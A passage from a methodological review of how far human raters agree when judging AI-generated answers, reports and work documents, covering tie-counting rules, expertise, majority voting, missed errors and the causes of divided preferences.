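Missed errors also distort tests of automated detectors. When Cecil and Freedman checked GPT-5's error reports against only the sections on which all first-pass annotators agreed, 2 percent counted as correct. When the standard included the experts' verdicts, 90 percent did. The 90 percent figure is probably too high, because GPT-5's own reports helped determine which sections the experts reviewed. In new runs whose reports had not gone to the experts, about 82 percent counted as correct.

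Some of the missed errors come from the experts' broader definition of an error. The instructions for first-pass annotators did not ask them to verify references or look for missing information, but the experts sometimes counted such problems as errors. The experts could also read comments from the annotators and GPT-5, which may have influenced them. But before they read any comments, they had found an error in 65 percent of their judgments and called it major in 35 percent.

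The experts were also an imperfect standard. When two of them reviewed the same section, they agreed 81 percent of the time, but alpha was only 0.05 because nearly all their verdicts were "error". Cecil and Freedman therefore advise against treating any single judgment as final.

On the first pass, the medical professionals caught fewer errors than the students and AI researchers did. Those two groups had been asked to find at least one source to guide their judgment, which may have helped more than the professionals' medical knowledge.

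Ratings of the whole answer also missed errors. Annotators first rated each answer's overall accuracy on a three-point scale, and these ratings correlated only moderately with the share of sections containing errors (−0.39). When an answer had one or two sections and every section contained an error, annotators still most often rated it fully accurate overall.

Cecil and Freedman also checked a sample from MedExpert, another dataset of medical chatbot answers in which experts had marked errors. Medical experts reviewed 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the original annotators had not, and found errors in 51 of them (78 percent). Some were arguably outside what MedExpert was meant to record, such as a cheese put in the wrong category in advice on eating during pregnancy. Others could have caused harm, including a claim about how much vaginal bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test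 that takes fluid from around the fetus.

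## Scientists and professionals comparing long reports

Cecil and Freedman's annotators missed most of the errors in chatbot answers that had only about eight sections. Raters of a research report have much more to read, along with citations to papers they may not know. Several companies and institutes now offer "deep research" systems that search for sources, read them and combine them into a long report. Developers often ask experts which of two reports they prefer to find out which system is better or whether an automated judge can be trusted.

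In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested how much developers can learn from such preferences. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI, hired five experts through a freelancing site. Four were computer scientists, and the fifth was a mathematician who had labeled computer science material before. The questions were all about computer science and came from users of research tools. The reports came from six systems, including OpenAI's Deep Research, the research assistant Elicit, the search service Perplexity and the institute's own ScholarQA.

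### Medals for three reports

For each question, an expert read three reports and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals for overall quality. Two reports could share a medal. Experts were told to use their own preferences, so they were not trained on a common standard. Each set of three took 45 to 50 minutes.

Two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions. The rankings gave three pairwise comparisons per question, or 600 in total, and the two experts agreed on 55.0 percent of them.

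Converting rankings into pairs gives credit for partial agreement. If one expert ranks the reports A, B, C and the other ranks them B, A, C, they disagree about the best report but agree on two of the three pairs, because both put A and B above C. Two experts who ranked at random and never called a tie would agree on half the pairs on average, as in any choice between two texts. The three pairs from one ranking are not independent, so the standard error of the 55.0 percent is between 2 points (for 600 independent pairs) and 3.5 points (for 200).

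The 55.0 percent figure comes from people with a relevant degree, but they often judged reports outside their own specialty because computer science is a broad field and the researchers assigned these questions at random.

### Comparing 55 percent with 73 percent

Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed 55 percent of the time, while OpenAI's labelers agreed 73 percent of the time on both summaries and WebGPT's answers. These figures aren't directly comparable because the studies treated ties differently. When one rater called a tie and the other had a preference, Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement, the summary study dropped the pair, and the WebGPT study counted half an agreement.

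Hwang and colleagues write that giving half credit for disagreements involving a tie would raise their agreement rate to 82.9 percent, but it could raise the rate to 77.5 percent at most. The experts gave different judgments on 45.0 percent of the pairs, so even if all of those involved a tie, half credit would add only 22.5 points to the original 55.0 percent.

One possible explanation is that the researchers gave full credit instead of half. If so, one expert called a tie and the other didn't on 27.9 percent of the pairs, and the two chose opposite reports on the remaining 17.1 percent. The table shows the result each counting rule would then give.

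| Rule | Agreement between two experts |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 55.0% |
| Half credit when only one expert calls a tie | 69.0% |
| Full credit when only one expert calls a tie | 82.9% |
| Drop every pair with a tie | about 72 to 76% |

The last row is a range because the paper doesn't report how many pairs both experts called a tie. The range holds if that was at most 10 percent of pairs.

If this reading is correct, when two experts each preferred one of the reports, they chose the same one about as often as OpenAI's labelers did. But the experts often disagreed about whether two reports were close enough to call a tie. Two of the doctors in Hosseini and colleagues' study also often disagreed about ties when judging short medical answers.

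Even after correcting for chance, agreement is lower with ties than without them. If each expert called a tie on 15 to 25 percent of the pairs, two experts would match by chance on 34 to 38 percent of them, and 55.0 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.3. Agreement of 73 percent without ties gives a kappa of 0.46.

### Similar and dissimilar systems

Agreement also depends on which reports the experts compare, as it did with OpenAI's easy and hard pairs of summaries. Hwang and colleagues ranked the six systems by the experts' overall preferences, then recalculated agreement for selected ones.

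| Systems compared | Agreement between two experts |
|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% |
| All except Elicit | 57.0% |
| The three ranked highest | 57.0% |
| The two ranked highest | 55.3% |
| Ranked first, third and last | 64.1% |
| Ranked first and last | 73.1% |

Experts agreed far more often when one system was clearly better. The increase came mainly from comparisons between the strongest and weakest systems. If each pairing was equally common, experts agreed on about 60 percent of comparisons in the other two pairings in the first, third and last groups, only slightly above the overall rate.

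The researchers also conclude that people agree less when the systems they compare are similar, but their figures don't support this. Experts agreed with each other as often when comparing the two best systems, which were closely related, as they did across all six. One of the two was ScholarQA, and the other was a small model trained on question-and-answer pairs collected from a research tool already in use.

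The evidence is weak because each row covers few judgments. Six systems form 15 possible pairings, so if the researchers sampled evenly, each pairing has about 40 comparisons, and the 73.1 percent has a standard error of about 7 points. Choosing the systems by the experts' rankings also tends to raise the figure for the extreme pair. If the experts happened to prefer the same reports from one system, that would raise both its rank and the agreement on its reports.

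Two experts may also agree often because both usually prefer the same system, as the InstructGPT and HaluQuestQA raters may have done. High agreement between experts comparing two very different systems is good evidence that one system is better, but weaker evidence that experts can agree about individual reports.

Formatting may also have affected the results. The researchers converted all reports to the same format to keep experts from favoring one system's style. They suspect the conversion hurt Elicit's reports, but leaving out Elicit raised agreement by only 2 points.

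### Deeper knowledge of the topic

If experts disagreed mainly because they didn't know enough about each question, people with deeper knowledge should agree more. Hwang and colleagues collected judgments at two further levels of expertise. At the near-expert level, the four computer scientists each judged reports on five questions in or close to their own area. At the deep-expert level, each of the five experts wrote five questions about topics they knew very well, ideally from their own research, and judged reports on those questions.

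Only one expert judged each question at these levels, so the study has no agreement rate between two near experts or two deep experts. A rate for deep experts would be hard to get because nobody else knows a question's purpose as well as its author. Instead, the researchers compared each expert's marks with an automated judge's marks on the same reports. This comparison can show whether experts' marks changed as their knowledge deepened, but not whether the experts agreed more with one another.

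| Quality | What the expert did | Deep experts compared with near experts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Flagged passages that did not address the question | Matched the judge more often |
| Coverage | Rated from 1 to 5 whether the report covered everything expected | Matched about equally often |
| Citation precision | Counted which citations were relevant to their claims | Matched about equally often |
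| Citation recall | Checked whether citations supported five to eight central claims | Matched less often |

The researchers suggest that people who know the literature well have more specific expectations about how much support a claim needs, which would explain the result for citation recall. Citation recall is the only quality for which both of the paper's measures, matching judgments and rank correlation, clearly changed in the same direction. For relevance, deep experts matched the judge more often, but the rank correlation did not improve. For coverage, the share of matches barely changed, while the correlation fell by more than half.

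None of the changes in the share of matching judgments is much larger than sampling error could produce with 60 pairs for near experts and 75 for deep experts. The two levels also differed in more than expertise, because the deep level added the mathematician, replaced Elicit with a different research system, and used new questions.

A follow-up helps explain why the relevance judgments differed. The researchers took 20 reports with many disagreements and showed the experts 151 passages where their answers differed from the automated judge's, along with the judge's reasoning where it existed. Experts could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective.

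Near experts and deep experts each kept their own answer only about 15 to 17 percent of the time. Near experts switched to the judge's answer more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. Hwang and colleagues found this contrast statistically significant, but their test assumes that the 151 passages are independent, even though they come from only 20 reports and a handful of people.

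For near experts, some disagreements probably came from missing information, since a short explanation changed their minds. A persuasive but wrong explanation could have done the same. Deep experts needed the information less, and in most of the disagreements they didn't defend, they thought either answer was acceptable. For example, someone who asks how two search methods compare might find a paragraph on their history useful or distracting, and knowing more about search methods wouldn't settle which.

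### An expert's scores and the same expert's preferences

The near and deep experts judged each report's relevance, coverage and citations, then ranked the three reports overall. This took about 90 minutes per question. The researchers could check which of an expert's scores best predicted that expert's ranking.

The experts gave weight to different qualities when they ranked the reports. One expert, called FancyFox in the paper, mostly ranked reports in line with their own scores for relevance and coverage. Another, WoolyCat, gave much more weight to citation recall and relevance. The experts' ratings of informativeness, background, organization and flow were also related to their rankings to different degrees.

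Hwang and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement reflects personal ideas of a good answer rather than random noise. This fits the written reasons given by Xu and colleagues' experts, where one physicist valued precision and another valued a helpful picture. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's ranking with the same expert's scores, so their finding can't be the result of two people scoring coverage with different strictness.

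But the data don't fully support this conclusion. Each computer scientist ranked reports for only ten questions, and the mathematician for five, so the links between scores and rankings are rough estimates. The experts also judged different questions. Citations may matter more in a report on a disputed empirical claim, and coverage in one that explains a concept. WoolyCat might have had more questions of the first kind. None of the experts ranked the same reports twice, which would have shown whether their personal weights were stable.

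### Agreement in other tests of research reports

Hwang and colleagues also surveyed 17 tests of research systems. In 12 of them, including their own, the developers checked automated scores against human judgments. Six of those 12 had people compare whole reports, and five of the six reported how well the people agreed with each other.

| Test | Questions | Systems compared | Agreement between raters |
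|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (the institute's own) | Real user questions in computer science | 6 | 55.0% |
| OpenScholar | Scientific questions written by experts | 3 | 68% |
| DeepResearch Bench | General questions selected by experts | 4 | 68.4% |
| ResearchQA | Questions mined from survey articles in 75 fields | 3 | 84% |
| DeepResearchGym | Real user questions on general topics | 7 | Cohen's kappa 0.87 |

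The survey lists these figures without their rules for counting ties. Differences in those rules alone could explain the gap between 55 percent and the two rates of about 68 percent. If the reading of the 82.9 percent figure above is correct, the Allen Institute's experts would have reached 69 percent agreement under the half-credit rule. The remaining two figures are too high for a different tie rule to close the gap as easily.

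The number of systems compared doesn't explain the differences in agreement. OpenScholar and ResearchQA each compared three systems, and their rates are 16 points apart. DeepResearchGym compared seven, the most of any test, and has the highest agreement. The range of quality among the systems probably matters more, because including one very weak system produces many easy comparisons, but the survey doesn't describe that range for each test.

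DeepResearchGym's kappa of 0.87 corresponds to roughly 91 to 94 percent agreement, depending on whether raters could call ties. It is well above the 0.65 that Fan and colleagues' trained raters reached when they compared answers with a reference. If DeepResearchGym's raters were choosing the report they preferred overall, they agreed far more often than raters elsewhere do. But they may have judged something narrower, or the systems they compared may have differed greatly.

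Subject matter could also explain some of the differences, since raters may find a general question easier to judge than a technical one in computer science. Expertise in the specific topic is unlikely to explain them, because all five studies assigned the questions at random for these comparisons.

### Professionals judging finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI test of how well AI produces the documents people make in their jobs. The full test covers 44 occupations, from nursing to real estate, and its tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, people who worked in the occupation compared an AI system's output with an experienced professional's. The graders saw the request and the reference files but not who had produced each version, and they spent over an hour on each comparison.

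The researchers scored each comparison as a win, tie or loss for the model. Like the WebGPT study, they counted half an agreement when only one of two graders called a tie. By this measure, two graders agreed 70.8 percent of the time.

That is close to the 69 percent that Hwang and colleagues' experts may have reached under the same rule, and to the 73 percent for WebGPT's labelers. Professionals who spent an hour grading did not exceed the range of agreement that hired labelers reached on much shorter texts. Their tasks were also much harder to judge, because many of the deliverables were slide decks, spreadsheets or drawings, and graders considered style and layout along with accuracy.

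Patwardhan and colleagues don't report a chance-corrected value because, they say, kappa and alpha are less suited to their ordered scores. But Krippendorff's alpha also works for ordered scores. If human and AI work were equally likely to win, 70.8 percent agreement would correspond to a chance-corrected value of about 0.42. The value would be somewhat lower after allowing for the graders' general preference for human work.

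Graders agreed most often about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, beat the human's work only 12.5 percent of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who each preferred the human's work 87.5 percent of the time would agree on 78 percent of comparisons by chance. For GPT-5, which won 39 percent of the time, they would agree by chance on only 52 percent. As models approach professional quality, chance produces less agreement, so agreement depends more on graders judging the merits of each piece of work the same way.

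The graders could sometimes guess which system produced a file. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Two graders who recognized the same system, or just recognized AI writing, could have agreed for reasons unrelated to quality.

In a second check, other professionals reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human. They could rate how serious the failure was or say that they disagreed and thought the model's work was better. They disagreed 23 percent of the time, which the researchers regard as roughly in line with the disagreement in the main comparison. The 23 percent may be an underestimate, because the other three options on the form all assumed that the first grader was right.

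### Pass or fail on stated requirements

Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) report almost perfect agreement in *MKA*, a Google DeepMind test of similar professional tasks. Each task provides files, such as floor plans, medical scans or financial charts, and requires a finished document. The professional who wrote the task also wrote its criteria, about 71 on average, and weighted each from 1 to 5. A second expert with the same kind of job reviewed the task.

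To measure agreement, the researchers took 50 tasks, each with one AI-written deliverable. Three experts in the field, who did not know which model had produced the work, independently marked each criterion as passed or failed and wrote down their reasons. Pairs of experts gave the same mark 99.8 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 99.7 percent of the criteria. Fleiss' kappa was 0.996.

The MKA study used GDPval's agreement measure for a different task. Its graders could only mark each criterion pass or fail, with no option to call a tie, so the measure becomes ordinary percentage agreement. More importantly, each criterion states the expected value, the tolerance or the required field, so a professional checking whether a workbook's total falls within a stated range has almost nothing to interpret. A GDPval grader comparing two workbooks has to decide how much a wrong total matters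 relative to a clearer layout.

Singh and colleagues say that near-unanimity is expected for criteria like these, but the agreement is still remarkably high. If the experts erred independently, each made about one mistake per thousand marks. By comparison, raters in Krishna and colleagues' study who checked single clauses for planted errors were right 93 percent of the time, and physicians in Zhao and colleagues' study matched the shared standard on 97 percent of calculation criteria, which also have one right answer.

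Part of the difference is that Krishna and colleagues' raters had to find the evidence in a long story, while an MKA criterion already contains the answer. Another part is that about 30 percent of the test's criteria depend on earlier ones, so a model that misreads a chart may fail several at once, and all three experts will record the same failures. Still, one mistake in a thousand is a very low rate for people inspecting long files by hand, and another panel might not match it.

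### What the MKA figure leaves out

The experts marked only the criteria with weights of 3 to 5, because Singh and colleagues wanted to concentrate on factual, numerical and structural requirements. About 48 percent of the criteria in the whole test have a weight of 1 or 2. The researchers acknowledge that agreement on the important criteria may not carry over exactly to minor formatting checks.

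They also removed some redundant criteria that high-scoring work had passed, so that the experts would see a reasonable mix of passes and failures. If anything, this probably lowered the agreement percentage, because the experts would have agreed on most of those easy passes.

Having one professional decide which criteria go on the list and how much each one counts also removes some of the possible disagreement before the filter is applied. Suppose one deliverable has every figure right but is hard to follow, while another is clear and persuasive but has one wrong figure. Experts using the list will agree on which criteria each one meets, and the weights will determine the scores, but the experts might still disagree about which document they would send to a client. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for its formatting and GPT-5 for its accuracy, so graders regularly had to make that kind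 of choice.

Scoring against a list of criteria can also miss faults that the list's author didn't foresee. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* that this method generally doesn't check an answer for wrong or unsupported statements outside the list. Two experts could agree that an answer meets every criterion even though it contains a false claim that no criterion covers.

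In the study by Patel and colleagues, the lists of criteria also varied. Three people with experience in grading business school cases each wrote criteria for the same ten questions, with the case and the instructor's solution in front of them but before they saw the AI's answer. Their lists averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two graders' lists differed in length by an average of 3.6. The paper also reports that the graders often gave the same answer different scores.

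The graders' standards probably differed more than the lengths of their lists suggest, because two lists of ten can contain different criteria. If all three had been given the same finished list, they would probably have agreed much more often, but their views of what the answer should contain would not have changed.

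## Why careful raters still disagree

Professionals agree almost every time when they check finished work against a fixed list of requirements, but about 71 percent of the time when they choose the better of two documents. The table compares these two cases with the other main ones. Its last eight rows cover narrower questions than which document is better. Where a study published no chance-corrected value, the last column gives one calculated from the raw agreement rate. The studies used different coefficients, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

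| Study and raters | Material | Question | Ties | Agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: two researchers | Reddit summaries | Best of four | Not allowed | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: two labelers | Reddit summaries | Better of two | Dropped | 72% | 0.44 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers, after discussion | Reddit summaries | Better of two | Dropped | about 95% | 0.90 |
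| Zhang and colleagues: screened raters | News summaries | Better of two | Allowed | – | 0.07 |
| Nakano and colleagues: two labelers | Answers with references | More useful | Half credit | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: two training labelers | Replies to customers' requests | Rank four to nine | Allowed | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Bai and colleagues: researcher and crowdworker | Chat responses | More helpful and honest | Weakest preferences removed | about 63% | 0.26 |
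| Xu and colleagues: subject experts | Explanatory answers | Better of two | Not allowed | about 78% | about 0.56 |
| Sachdeva and colleagues: three annotators | Original and revised answers | Better of two | Allowed | – | 0.31 |
| Hwang and colleagues: computer science experts | Research reports | Rank three | Exact match | 55.0% | about 0.3 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues: professionals | Work documents | AI's or professional's | Half credit | 70.8% | about 0.42 |
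| Sachdeva and colleagues: the same three annotators | Original and revised answers | More complete | Allowed | – | 0.83 |
| Hosseini and colleagues: two doctors | Short medical answers | More correct | Exact match, four options | 42% | 0.14 |
| Fabbri and colleagues: experts, before revising | News summaries | Score four qualities | Scores from 1 to 5 | – | 0.41 |
| Liu, Fabbri and colleagues: crowd workers | News summaries | Is this fact present? | None | – | 0.75 |
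| Fan and colleagues: trained raters | Exam and forum answers | Covers more of a reference | Allowed | 77–83% | 0.65 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas: physicians | Health answers | Is the criterion met? | None | 77.5% | 0.36 |
| Bologna and colleagues: physicians | Health answers | Are risks communicated? | Exact match, three options | 49% | 0.24 |
| Singh and colleagues: professionals | Work documents | Is the criterion met? | None | 99.8% | 0.996 |

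### The usual range

Agreement rates for six of the eleven overall judgments fall between 60 and 75 percent, but similar raw rates can differ greatly after correcting for chance. Ziegler and colleagues' researchers agreed 61 percent of the time on the best of four summaries, and Bai and colleagues' raters agreed 63 percent of the time on the better of two responses. Corrected for chance, the first rate is nearly twice the second.

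How often the same people agree depends on what they are comparing. OpenAI's researchers, answering the same question each time, agreed on about 65 percent of the hardest pairs of summaries and about 80 percent of the easiest.

How ties are counted can change an agreement rate even more. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a paper on AI systems that propose research ideas, reports that two people comparing the ideas gave the same judgment 44 percent of the time and contradicted each other 10 percent of the time. If both figures describe the same comparisons, in the remaining 46 percent one person called a tie and the other did not. Counting each of those as half an agreement would raise the rate to 67 percent, and dropping every comparison that either person called a tie could raise it to as much as 81 percent. These figures are rough, because the confidence interval for the 44 percent runs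 from 30 to 58.

If opinion splits the same way on every item, 60 percent agreement between two raters corresponds to a 72-to-28 split, and 75 percent to an 85-to-15 split. Such splits are expected when the texts are similar in quality. Developers often compare similar texts, because they want to know whether a new model beats a slightly older one, or which of two outputs from one model is better. The usual range of agreement therefore comes from overall judgments on similar texts, made without discussion and under lenient tie rules.

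Narrowing the question does not guarantee more agreement. Agreement was only 0.14 among the doctors who compared the correctness of short medical answers, and 0.36 among HealthBench's physicians, who marked one criterion at a time. In most of the rows with high agreement, someone other than the rater had already decided what the answer had to contain.

### Three votes against one

An overall agreement rate of 72 percent could mean that raters lean toward one option by a similar margin in every comparison, or that they all agree on some comparisons and split evenly on others. Data from Stiennon and colleagues help distinguish these cases. On comparisons that several labelers had judged, a single labeler matched the researchers 72 percent of the time, and the most common choice of three labelers matched them 77 percent of the time.

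Suppose a share p of raters prefers one summary, and let d = 2p − 1. This lean is 0 when opinion splits evenly and 1 when everyone agrees. Two raters then agree with probability

(1 + d²) / 2

A majority of three picks the favored summary with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), so the lean of the majority is (3d − d³)/2 instead of d. A fourth rater agrees with that majority with probability

(1 + (3d² − d⁴)/2) / 2

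At 72 percent agreement, d² is 0.44 and p is about 0.83. The table gives the predictions for both explanations.

| | One labeler | Majority of three | Majority of five | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An 83-to-17 lean on every comparison | 72% | 78% | 81% | 83% |
| Unanimous on 44%, coin tosses on 56% | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| OpenAI's result | 72% | 77% | – | – |

OpenAI's result is close to the first prediction. It would be exactly 77 percent if, for example, half the comparisons split about 90 to 10 and the other half about 74 to 26. Under the same formulas, at most about 19 percent of the comparisons can have been even splits, but that limit rises to 40 percent if the true figure for three votes was 75 percent. The paper doesn't give a margin of error for the 77 percent or the number of comparisons behind it.

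Evidence from another task also suggests that some items are harder than others. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers studied texts that three people had sorted into categories. They called a text clear if the first two people agreed and ambiguous if they did not, then compared AI models' labels with the third person's. In the studies where people agreed least, the models' agreement with the third person fell from about 0.81 on clear texts to 0.65 on ambiguous ones. If all the texts had been equally hard to categorize, disagreement between the first two people would have been unrelated to the third person's label, and the models would have matched that label equally well on both kinds.

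The vote calculation assumes that raters judge independently and that ties don't matter. Most importantly, it assumes that researchers and labelers share preferences, because the "fourth rater" in OpenAI's data is a researcher. If the two groups lean in opposite directions, taking a majority vote among labelers lowers their agreement with researchers. For example, if 83 percent of labelers prefer Summary A and 83 percent of researchers prefer Summary B, one labeler matches a researcher 28 percent of the time, and a majority of three only 22 percent. This could have happened in 2019, if those labelers really did favor copied sentences that the researchers disliked. In 2020 the labelers agreed with researchers about as often as with each other, as they would if the two groups shared preferences.

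Even people from the same group may have different preferences. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared stories by different AI models. For two pairs of models, with 20 pairs of stories each, the share of pairs in which a reader preferred the same model ranged from 30 to 90 percent. If all seven readers had identical tastes, chance would typically produce a range of about 30 points rather than 60, because each reader's rate has a standard error of about 11 points with 20 pairs. The majority preference of three readers would therefore depend on which three the researchers chose. Stories probably leave more room for taste than summaries do.

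The test also doesn't distinguish mistakes from minority views, since either can produce an 83-to-17 split. To separate them, researchers have to look at what the raters disagreed about.

### Ten reasons for divided preferences

*Diverging Preferences* sorts disagreements by cause. The researchers took comparisons from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in which raters had preferred opposite responses, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. The remaining comparisons made up 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2. The researchers read 100 of them from each dataset and identified ten causes, which they grouped into four classes.

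| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
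| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160 percent because one disagreement can have several causes. In a typical example of the most common cause, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53. In an example of an unclear request, someone told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described what such a server does, and the other displayed a command prompt for the user to type into.

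The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error, and that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influence more than 75 percent of them. Their taxonomy supports this conclusion only in part. It has a class for mistakes in the responses but none for mistakes by the raters, and the researchers inferred the causes from the texts. If a hurried rater picked the wrong answer and the two answers differed in length, they would probably classify the case as a disagreement over length. When three of the researchers labeled the causes of 50 new disagreements from each dataset, their kappa was only about 0.59, so the causes were not always obvious to them.

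The 39 and 24 percent figures also depend on how many people judged each comparison. If four raters each sided with the majority view 83 percent of the time, any two of them would agree on 72 percent of comparisons, but at least one of the four would dissent on 52 percent. A group can therefore be divided on many comparisons even when pairs of raters agree at an ordinary rate.

A later study, *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), asked native Arabic speakers to score AI responses from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness and explain their scores, which makes errors easier to find. The researchers examined the 50 responses with the widest disagreement, all of which had received both a 1 and a 5. They counted a score as an error if the rater's own explanation did not support it, and found only a few. One involved a response to a parent who asked at what age to let a daughter live with her boyfriend.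 The response received two 1s and a 5.

This is better evidence that raters can sincerely give opposite scores, but it doesn't show how common that is, because the researchers chose the most extreme cases on a subject where values differ. A rater can also misread a response and then write an explanation that fits the misreading.

### Close options

Raters agree less when two summaries are close in quality, and the most direct evidence for this comes from OpenAI's easy and hard pairs. Hwang and colleagues' experts also agreed far more often when comparing the best system with the worst than when comparing the two best. The same thing happens in diagnosis. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists reading breast biopsies reached the right diagnosis about 75 percent of the time overall, but only 48 percent on borderline cases with abnormal cells.

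Extra votes help least where options are close. By the formula above, if two raters agree 60 percent of the time, a majority of three agrees with a fourth rater only 64 percent of the time, at three times the cost. Even with unlimited votes, the majority would agree with another rater only 72 percent of the time. A team ranking two systems with money for 300 labels usually does better to judge 300 pairs once than 100 pairs three times, since each new pair adds information about the systems. Stiennon and colleagues did this, collecting one label for most comparisons.

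When two texts are about equally good, training and discussion can teach raters to break the near-tie in the same way, for example by always preferring the shorter summary. Agreement would rise, but the labels would then reflect that rule rather than a difference in quality. A tie option lets raters report that they see no difference, but they then disagree about how large a difference must be to count. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on automated judges, gives differences in this threshold as one reason that people with identical instructions reach different but internally coherent verdicts.

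### Different weights on the same qualities

Careful raters can still disagree because they weigh the same qualities differently. Sachdeva and colleagues' annotators agreed closely on which of two answers was more complete but much less on which was better. *Judging with Confidence* gives the example of one rater who puts safety first and another who puts helpfulness first.

Instructions that rank the qualities can reduce this kind of disagreement. Nakano and colleagues roughly ranked the criteria for WebGPT's labelers, with unsupported claims first. But the results then depend partly on the ranking. Stiennon and colleagues call the trade-off between a summary's length and its coverage an arbitrary decision. Their best models wrote longer summaries than people did, and when the researchers corrected for length, labelers' preference for the models' summaries fell by about 5 points, to around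 65 percent. Labelers who more strongly preferred short summaries could also have lowered that figure without making any errors.

Discussion may also bring raters closer to agreement, but only if someone gives up a preference, since no fact can settle how much a missing detail matters. If 17 percent of people prefer shorter answers, a majority vote among three raters picks the longer answer about 92 percent of the time, so the votes used to train a model contain little evidence of the minority's preference.

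*Diverging Preferences* reports that reward models trained in the usual way predicted nearly as strong a preference on comparisons that had divided raters as on those where raters agreed, even when they were trained on every individual judgment instead of the majority's. The researchers then built reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. These were better at identifying the divided comparisons, by 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This approach preserves the disagreement instead of trying to remove it, but it requires several judgments on at least some items, which most of OpenAI's early data lacks.

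Narrower questions raise agreement because raters no longer have to weigh one quality against another. Someone still has to combine the answers into a score, and in Singh and colleagues' test, the professional who wrote each task decided how much each answer counted. If three professionals each made that decision, the disagreement would return.

### Unequal knowledge and missed errors

When raters lack a fact, an explanation can change their judgment, as it often did for Hwang and colleagues' near experts. But gaps in knowledge seem to explain only part of the disagreement in the table, since Xu and colleagues' experts agreed only slightly more often than WebGPT's contractors did.

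Discussion is the most natural remedy when some raters lack a relevant fact, because one person who knows it can tell the others. A majority vote can make the result worse. Suppose only 30 percent of raters know that blood thinners don't dissolve clots, and everyone else prefers the answer that implies they do. One rater picked at random chooses the better answer 30 percent of the time, but a majority of three chooses it only 22 percent of the time. A correct reference answer can supply the missing fact, but training in how to use a rating form doesn't. Hiring people who already have the knowledge is expensive, and Xu and colleagues ended up with only about a third of those they tried out.

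Unlike other causes of disagreement, missed errors can also raise agreement. Cecil and Freedman's annotators usually agreed about sections of medical answers because they overlooked the same errors, and they disagreed mostly when only one of them noticed a problem.

The right way to combine raters' judgments is therefore different for errors. In the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 sections contain an error, and each annotator catches 20 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 2 percent of the correct sections. The table shows what three annotators working independently would find under two rules.

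| Rule | Errors found, of 400 | False alarms, of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 80 | 12 |
| Flag if at least two of three do | 42 | 1 |
| Flag if any of the three does | 195 | 35 |

A majority vote finds only about half as many errors as one annotator does, because it discards errors that only a minority of annotators flagged. Counting every flag finds more than twice as many errors as one annotator does, but someone then has to check 230 flags, 35 of which are wrong. If some errors are hard for everyone to spot, the gain from counting every flag will be smaller.

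Smaller questions help with errors that a rater can see in one sentence, but they take more time and don't help with omissions.

### Vague questions

Careful raters can disagree because the person who asked the AI left something out of the question, or because the researchers didn't tell raters exactly what to judge.

In HealthBench, physicians disagreed about twice as often when a question lacked context or used ambiguous wording. Supplying the missing details could reduce this disagreement, but it would make the test less like real use, where people often leave them out. A vote only shows which reading is most popular, and raters who discuss the question can settle on a reading the person never intended.

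*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) gives evidence on vague instructions as a source of disagreement. Native speakers of eleven languages judged 179 AI answers that a fixed inspector had also judged. Their judgments of whether an answer was correct matched the inspector's almost perfectly (kappa 0.932). The speakers then said whether each of the 142 answers they had judged incorrect showed "compositional collapse", a type of reasoning failure. On that question, their agreement with the inspector was barely above chance (kappa 0.093).

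Carelessness can't explain this disagreement, since the same people judged correctness reliably. The two sides worked from the same core definition, but the wording, format and example differed. The paper's example was a clear case in which a model computed a quantity and then left it out of the final step. People who took this example as typical may have applied the label too narrowly, and the paper says this can't be ruled out. If they did, one sentence in the instructions could have caused much of the disagreement.

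Training and explicit rules should work well here, because the raters have the skill they need but lack a definition. For example, Philipp and colleagues' rule says that "O" is too vague when the correct answer is "O negative". But each rule takes time to write and covers only the cases its writer thought of, and an example in the instructions can teach raters something the researchers did not intend.

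### Raters who disagree with themselves

Few studies of AI answers ask people to judge the same item twice. The most useful one outside medicine is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people prefer answers that draw on what an AI assistant remembers about them. Participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research. They judged pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, so they didn't have to guess what a question meant or what the asker wanted.

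Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
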